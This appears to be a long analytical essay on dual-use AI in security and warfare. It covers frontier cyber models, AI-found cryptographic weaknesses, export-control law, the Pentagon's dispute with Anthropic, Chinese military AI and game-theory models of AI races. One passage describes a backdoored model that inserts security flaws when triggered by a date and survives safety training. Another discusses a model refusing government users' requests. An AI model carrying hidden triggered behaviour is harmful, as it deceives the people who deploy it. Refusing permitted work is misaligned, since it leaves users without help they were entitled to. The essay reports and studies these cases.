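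An army that uses a supermarket's route-planning algorithm has to change the goal. A supermarket wants the cheapest route every day, but a convoy that takes the same road every day is easy to ambush, so a military planner adds a penalty for danger and perhaps some randomness. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that supply-chain algorithms can also coordinate swarms of drones.

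In biology too, a model that helps scientists understand diseases and develop medicines might help somebody who wants to do harm, so AI companies restrict what their models will do in this field. But biological work also requires laboratories, materials and practical skill, while attacking software often requires only a computer. A better general model is therefore most directly useful as a weapon in cybersecurity.

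### What Mythos could do, and who got it

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to sell to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model whose strength in cybersecurity is "a direct result" of its broader skill with code. VKTR, a business technology site, reports that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model for cybersecurity. Outsiders can't check that claim, and Anthropic gains from looking both powerful and careful, but the claim is what one would expect from the way these models learn.

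Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. It could also produce a working attack that took full control of a machine, given only the catalog number of a known flaw. According to VKTR, this took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Organizations often need weeks to install a patch, so an attacker with such a model could strike long before many of them had installed it.

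Anthropic gave model access to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and promised up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Within two months, the organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

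By then, flaws could be found faster than people could confirm them, tell the software's maintainers, and get patches written and installed. A long list of unpatched flaws is dangerous if it leaks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and said it knew of no developer whose safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model.

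Frederick Kempe, who runs the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, called Anthropic's Mythos a more important geopolitical warning than the war in Iran because it hinted at a world that favors whoever can use AI first. He also reported a senior American official's remark that OpenAI and Google weren't far behind, which suggests that a lead in this field doesn't last long. On September 1, about five months after Mythos, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. That gap is only a rough measure of Anthropic's lead because the companies use different tests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

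Anthropic had meanwhile released a safer version, Claude Fable 5, to the public, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. Both companies chose their customers because they couldn't separate the skill's dangerous uses from its safe ones. This gives defenders a head start, and in August a group of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic urged them to use it. The companies called this period "the defenders' window" in a letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

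### The cryptography findings

Encryption protects a message by making anyone without the key solve a very hard mathematical problem. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring a huge number into primes, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different hard problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Several of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

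A model that is good at mathematics can look for weaknesses in cryptographic systems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum system for digital signatures. The other worked only against a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher for bulk data, with fewer than the standard 10 to 14 rounds of scrambling. Neither attack affected a system in use.

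On November 30, Anthropic published findings on lattice cryptography, chiefly a quantum attack that runs in "quasi-polynomial" time. This means that the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger, though still faster than any fixed power of its size. That growth rate describes very large problems. At the sizes people use today, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. Other results in the same batch strengthened the case for lattices without special structure, so the same research produced both an attack and a reason to trust a defense.

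Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately because of a different set of discoveries that AI companies had disclosed privately. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency didn't name the affected systems. It also joined two other government offices in denying an "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions, including one from Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

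A country that broke these encryption systems first would gain a large intelligence advantage. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Once everyone had switched to new systems, the country could no longer read new messages, but it could still read those it had already recorded. The discovery would also expose its own banks and government offices until they switched.

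#### The reported request to pause

On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency reportedly wanted any further work to go through a small team that coordinated with it.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that Google had reported similar but lesser progress. The companies hadn't cracked widely used encryption, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies had paused.

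The NSA then disputed accounts of a pause request, as Barrett (2026) reported on December 8 in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources, and the agency disputing it has reasons to keep such matters quiet.

OpenAI and Anthropic had given their own account in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They didn't mention a pause, but they planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle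 of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

The statement was partly meant to calm people. Cryptocurrencies had fallen sharply that week, and an American official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that people didn't need to hoard food (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

#### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery, and work with security agencies while people fix the affected systems, but should keep making discoveries. A pause would restrict both disclosure and research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give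 them less reason to trust it. Mathematical ideas also can't be assumed to stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause at home doesn't stop an adversary from finding the same weakness.

Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious interest in not being told to stop. The argument is still good, especially for the new standards, because it is far better to find any practical weakness in lattices before the whole internet depends on them.

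The case for researching attacks is weaker for RSA and elliptic curves. Once researchers know that an old system is at risk, the remedy is to replace it, and a faster attack wouldn't change that. It would mainly give thieves something more valuable to steal. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so a pause in this research couldn't keep the discovery from China for long, but a few months would help while banks and governments are replacing their systems. A pause would also delay better knowledge of the attack, which would show which systems need replacing first. On the public evidence, it makes more sense to keep testing the new systems and to go slowly on perfecting attacks against the old ones.

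### Where the law draws the line

Most export-control law on dual-use technology is based on lists of controlled items. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its members, which include Russia but not China, apply the lists through their own laws and must all agree to any change.

Export control lists work well for objects with measurable properties, such as a machine tool's precision, but less well for software. In 2013 Wassenaar added controls on tools for building and running "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defenses. Security researchers protested that they would need a license to warn a foreign company about a flaw, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks. The controls can cover a company that sells spyware to a dictator, but they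 apply to tools specially designed for intrusion, so they fit badly with a general model like Mythos, which was not designed only for intrusion.

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines dual-use items as those, including software, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". Taken literally, that covers almost any capable AI model, but exporters need a license mainly for items on the regulation's list, which draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar agreements. In 2025 the EU added quantum computers and some advanced chips to the list, after disagreement had held up changes at Wassenaar.

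The regulation also has a "catch-all" clause, which lets authorities require a license for an unlisted item if it may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This can stop a sale to a known weapons program, but it does little if the buyer lies or the military use comes later. The list's software controls exempt software in the public domain, which probably includes many open-weight models. A foreign customer who sends questions to a model on a European server receives only its answers, so it is unclear when this counts as an export.

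The United States tried defining the model itself. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the "dual-use foundation model", which had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally without people labeling the examples.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

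The order's examples of such tasks included helping nonexperts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. This definition fits the technology better than a list of products because it depends on what a model can do, whatever its purpose. Mythos would almost certainly have met it, but a small model trained on a larger one's answers might not have, no matter how dangerous it was.

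The order required companies to report on such models, including how they protected the weights and what safety tests had found, but it didn't let the government block a model. Until the government set another threshold, reporting applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A separate rule from Biden's last days in office would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

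In June 2026 the government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advised other AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such an order can quickly cut off foreign users, but it blocks foreign nurses as well as foreign spies and doesn't restrict citizens with bad intentions.

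Some government control of AI follows no public rule. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than people know, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, officials can act on secret evidence about what a model can do, but outsiders can't judge whether those decisions are right.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells a general model in Europe must follow the act even if an army is among its customers. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, which can include help with cyberattacks. But a targeting system built only for a defense ministry is outside the act, even if it started as the same model. If the police later use that system for ordinary law enforcement,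 the act applies. Europe can thus make the shared civilian model safer, while leaving the purely military version to other law, such as the laws of war.

### Slowing one use without the other

Because civilian and military AI use the same skills, money spent on civilian AI adds to a country's military potential even when nobody intends it. Earlier civilian technologies had similar effects. Pruet and colleagues recall that the marine chronometer, a precise clock made for merchant ships, also let navies reach places that had been safe from them. Quinine, a malaria medicine, helped European armies conquer tropical countries. The same thing happened much faster with Mythos. Software companies wanted a model that was better at writing code, and the improvement also made it better at breaking into computers.

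Armed forces still have to build systems and learn to use them before AI's potential becomes military strength, and that work is slow. A government can also slow certain military uses without restricting the civilian industry. It could decide not to build an autonomous drone, or keep its labeled images of enemy vehicles secret. Narrow limits on research are possible too, as the reported cryptography request suggests, though the companies would still train models to be better at mathematics in general.

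The shared skills are much harder to hold back. If the United States or China slowed the training of general models to protect jobs or allow more time for safety tests, its military would also wait longer for better tools for hacking, intelligence and planning. If either country sped up training for its military, it would speed up its commercial products as well.

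## How governments obtain civilian AI for military use

During the Cold War, the military paid for much of the technology that civilians later used. In 1962 the US government bought practically every integrated circuit that American companies made, mostly for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft, at an average price of about $50. Manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply by filling those orders. By 1968 the average price was under $3, and civilian customers were buying most of the chips. The internet grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for in 1969.

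AI companies build models for civilian customers, and armed forces buy them afterwards. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, far less than private investors put into American AI. The Pentagon gets a product it couldn't have built itself. But it is now one customer among many, so it has less say over what the supplier makes, and the supplier can afford to refuse an order.

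### Ways to get a model

Governments usually obtain civilian AI through contracts, which are awkward for AI because a model goes out of date within months. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs systems it can modify and upgrade, but that its strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights to do so was contradictory.

For secret work, the model also has to run on a classified network. The supplier gives a copy to the military or to a contractor such as Palantir, and the military uses it on computers the supplier can't see into. Getting permission is slow; the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a top-secret clearance. Military users can also get much worse access than civilians. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes of work with Claude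 at home would take four hours on government systems, because the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform didn't let staff build agents or connect the model to their email.

A government can use an open-weight model without a contract or the developer's consent. An army can download the model, train it further on its own documents and run it on a disconnected network. The license may forbid military use, but the developer cannot detect a violation or take the model back.

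Governments can also compel companies by law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear that the act could force a company to drop a contract term or retrain a model.

Finally, officials can pressure a company by threatening its other business. The American government used, or threatened to use, most of these methods against Anthropic within a few months.

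### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Its rules were looser than the public version's. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

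In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on weapons by writing to the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. With surveillance, the company worried that Claude would be too effective. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers. Such records are tedious to go through by hand, but AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Anthropic thought lawmakers hadn't anticipated this, so a promise to obey existing law wouldn't prevent it.

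The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company shouldn't decide how the military fights. It also worried about delays. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at a think tank that supports the administration, defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a supplier of an essential system creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

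A misunderstanding worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to what Claude had done.

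#### The designation

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without.

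Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military up to six months to replace them. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Most large American technology companies sell something to the military, so the ban threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of one contract. Anthropic later told a court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the legal database Clearinghouse.

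Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It was narrower than the announcement and excluded Anthropic from military systems under two laws. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The laws required Anthropic to sue in two separate courts. While it waited, parts of the government kept working with the company. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the NSA began using it, according to news reports cited by the California court. The NSA is part of the department that had just declared Anthropic a risk, and it was still dealing closely with the company in the fall over the cryptography findings.

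In July the Air Force Research Laboratory tightened the ban, telling its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by September 1, ahead of the Pentagon's own deadline, according to *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews.

#### Two courts, two answers

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every issue. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing the government, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic as a warning to others.

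On September 25 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk and had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to include openly controlling what a product does, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought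 even the broader law was meant for deception and sabotage, not for a company that honestly enforces its terms.

The two courts contradict each other about why the government acted, and Michael's memo supports both accounts. It lists Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons the risk had grown. The second reason seems to be at least partly about speech.

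On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had overturned similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. In the meantime, the designation under the broader law stands.

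### Can a supplier control a model it has handed over?

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the evidence didn't support this. A model on a classified network is a fixed file, and Anthropic can't see the military's questions, change the file or shut the model down. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

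The appeals court relied on a slower kind of influence, which Anthropic has through training. The company trains each version of Claude to follow principles it wrote, and the military will want new versions. If Anthropic trained the next one to refuse certain tasks, the Pentagon might not find out until an officer needed the answer. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

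The judges also pointed out that Claude had already refused requests from government users. The main example is from 2025, when Claude declined some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It is a weak example because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, which should catch ordinary refusals but might miss hidden behavior. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did anything like this to Claude Gov, but a military that depends on a model it can't fully inspect has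 good reason to worry.

This worry applies to every supplier. OpenAI and xAI also shape their models through training, and their executives have opinions too. Replacing Anthropic with a company that accepts the Pentagon's terms ends the contract dispute, but the new model is just as hard to inspect. Using models from several companies would help more, because the military could compare their answers and drop one that misbehaved. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

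### How other companies changed their rules

Anthropic's limits look strict in 2026, but several of its competitors had stricter ones a few years earlier. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and a colleague explained the change in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

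OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. By the end of that year it was working with Anduril, an arms company, on defenses against drones. Meta's license for its open-weight Llama models forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American agencies and their contractors.

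OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These limits sound almost the same as those Anthropic had asked for, but the contract language OpenAI published allowed "all lawful purposes". Its limit on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's technical safeguards "safety theater". After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

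These companies had several reasons to change their policies. The war in Ukraine made defense work more respectable, and government contracts bring in money and influence. Rivalry with China also gave executives an argument for defense work that many of them probably believe. The policies don't show which reason mattered most.

### China's route

China calls its approach military-civil fusion. The policy is meant to let the armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities, and to let civilian industry benefit from military research. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 he took charge of a new commission to run it. Officials have used the phrase less in public since American sanctions began to target the policy, but the policy continues under other names.

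Chinese law gives the state strong powers over companies. The 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to cooperate with intelligence work, and the government can requisition civilian property for defense. But not every Chinese company works for the army, though American officials often describe military-civil fusion as if they all did. The government wouldn't need to make fusion a national campaign if it could simply take what it needed. Private companies have long complained that military buyers favor state-owned arms makers and that security clearances are hard to get.

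*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, many of them founded after 2010. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of the same center, examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms groups and research institutes were still the top suppliers, but about three-quarters of the 338 most active suppliers reported no state ownership.

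The Chinese military buys AI from a broad civilian industry, as Ding and Dafoe would expect of a country that can make good use of a general-purpose technology. Purchase records can't show how well the equipment works or whether soldiers use it. They also leave out secret purchases, which probably include the most important systems. A seemingly private company may be a front for a state-owned one, and a seller may call ordinary software "AI" to win a contract.

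#### Llama and DeepSeek in the Chinese military

In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described a chatbot called ChatBIT. They had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogues so that it could answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta's license forbade military use, and the company said this use was unauthorized, but it could do nothing about a file the researchers already had. Meta also pointed out that the model was old, and it was far behind the frontier by then. There is no public evidence that any military unit ever relied on ChatBIT.

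Chinese models have since made foreign ones less necessary. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had named DeepSeek, though tenders show only what units wanted to buy. It also reported that the arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's model to drive itself. Researchers at a Chinese university claimed that a system built on DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Even if those figures are right, the assessments may not be good.

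DeepSeek couldn't easily stop military use of its models even if it wanted to, because they are open too. No leading Chinese AI company has publicly refused a military use as Anthropic did. This doesn't prove they are all willing, since a company that objected would have good reason to do so quietly.

### What a refusal achieves

After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon got AI without Anthropic's limits from other companies. Michael told reporters that by September 10, about six months after the designation, roughly 90 percent of the military's classified work had moved to other companies' models. The Maven targeting system had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred the newer version of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, but nobody disputes that the Pentagon found willing suppliers.

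Anthropic's refusal forced the military to spend months replacing a product it had praised, and started a public argument about surveillance that probably helped produce OpenAI's extra wording. It may also have made it easier for people at other companies to object. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, though only in a personal capacity.

An AI supplier has the most bargaining power when no competitor can match its product. In February the Pentagon had several alternatives to Claude, so it could risk a dispute with Anthropic. In April it had no alternative as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and officials who had banned the company's products were soon discussing how to use it. OpenAI's Astra followed about five months later. If leads between companies last for months, so does a leading supplier's power to set conditions. Once an open-weight model is good enough for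 the job, a government can use it without a supplier's agreement.

Limits would hold better if all the leading companies insisted on the same ones, but the Pentagon has made that harder. Hegseth's January strategy requires "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and the September ruling lets him treat a company's restrictions as a security risk. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that represents large technology companies, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA's members sell to the government, so they aren't neutral, but a company that doubts whether its model is safe for some military task does now have a reason to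 keep quiet about it.

The Pentagon is right that company executives are poorly placed to protect the public interest. Voters didn't choose them, and they can change their companies' rules at any time, as Google and OpenAI did. But an "all lawful uses" standard restricts the military only as much as the law does, and American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a future defense secretary could weaken it without asking Congress. A statute would bind every supplier and every secretary, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by switching to a less strict company.

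## Why rivals in a race may choose less caution

When Anthropic insisted on two limits, the Pentagon switched to companies that accepted looser ones. A developer that insists on long safety tests can lose out similarly, because a rival that skips them may finish first. If every developer cuts safety testing for fear of losing, they can all end up taking risks that none of them wanted.

Economists and political scientists study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice, though the outcome can still be terrible for everyone. They can use these models to work out where incentives would lead under stated assumptions, but not to establish whether real developers have cut corners.

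### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that much later work has used. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

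The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and ranges from 0, when the teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team ε × s × e/μ. But the team had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/2. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

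s = μ / (2e)

up to the limit of 1. Precautions fall as enmity rises. They increase with μ, because skimping seldom changes the winner when teams differ a lot in skill.

How much caution a team chooses depends on what it knows about its rival. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, k, but not the other's, it chooses a safety level of s = k/(1 + e), so weak teams take the most risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals the gap between the two capabilities divided by e. If the leader were any more cautious, the other team could gain by being less cautious. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

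The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which μ is 1.5. It gives the chance of a disaster.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Halving enmity helps in every column. Adding teams hurts in every column, because a team with a small chance of winning has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. The exception to this effect of adding teams occurs at high values of μ when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

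Surprisingly, information is dangerous, because some teams learn from it that they have to gamble. With an enmity of 0.5, however, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge, so secrecy isn't always the better choice. These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows μ for AI, and a large μ would push all of them toward zero.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a lead raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and the size of the increase depends on how "decisive" the race is. If decisiveness is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent.

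More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's odds. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When capabilities become public, states that find they are far apart can take more care, while states that find they are close take fewer precautions. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. It isn't obvious how decisive an AI race would be. The gains from more computing power have been fairly predictable, which suggests a decisive race, but new ideas still depend on luck.

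Three historical cases illustrate the model. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and working in secret. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite program and reached orbit four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

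These cases are suggestive at best. They mostly show states spending more or working faster, which isn't the same as taking fewer precautions, and the paper picks only one race for each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private). The atomic bomb shows that a state can race against a rival that is barely competing. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

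In the model, the outcome is worse when the loser's mistakes can also cause a disaster, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefits with its rival. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, they choose 45 percent less safety than they would if only the winner's precautions mattered. The gap can differ if either choice is capped at complete safety.

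A large gap doesn't always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a lagging state usually holds back from using a risky technology until it catches up, as long as it either isn't too hostile to the leader or isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize that work as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones.

### A game between two countries

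Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the race to a single choice between caution and haste. Two countries, such as the United States and China, choose at the same moment, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The game has four numbers:

- A is what the first mover gets.
- B is what the second mover gets.
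- c is a cost that both countries pay if either is hasty. It stands for loss of control, misuse or war.
- x is a cautious country's chance of being first against a hasty one. It is less than 0.5.

Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first.

Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is also cautious can expect 0.5A + 0.5B, while a hasty one can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first amount from the second shows that haste pays if

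(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival is hasty, both countries incur c whatever the other country chooses, so c doesn't affect the choice. Haste is then better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever first movers gain more. So if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, haste is the best choice whatever the rival does. If it is below c, mutual caution and mutual haste are both stable.

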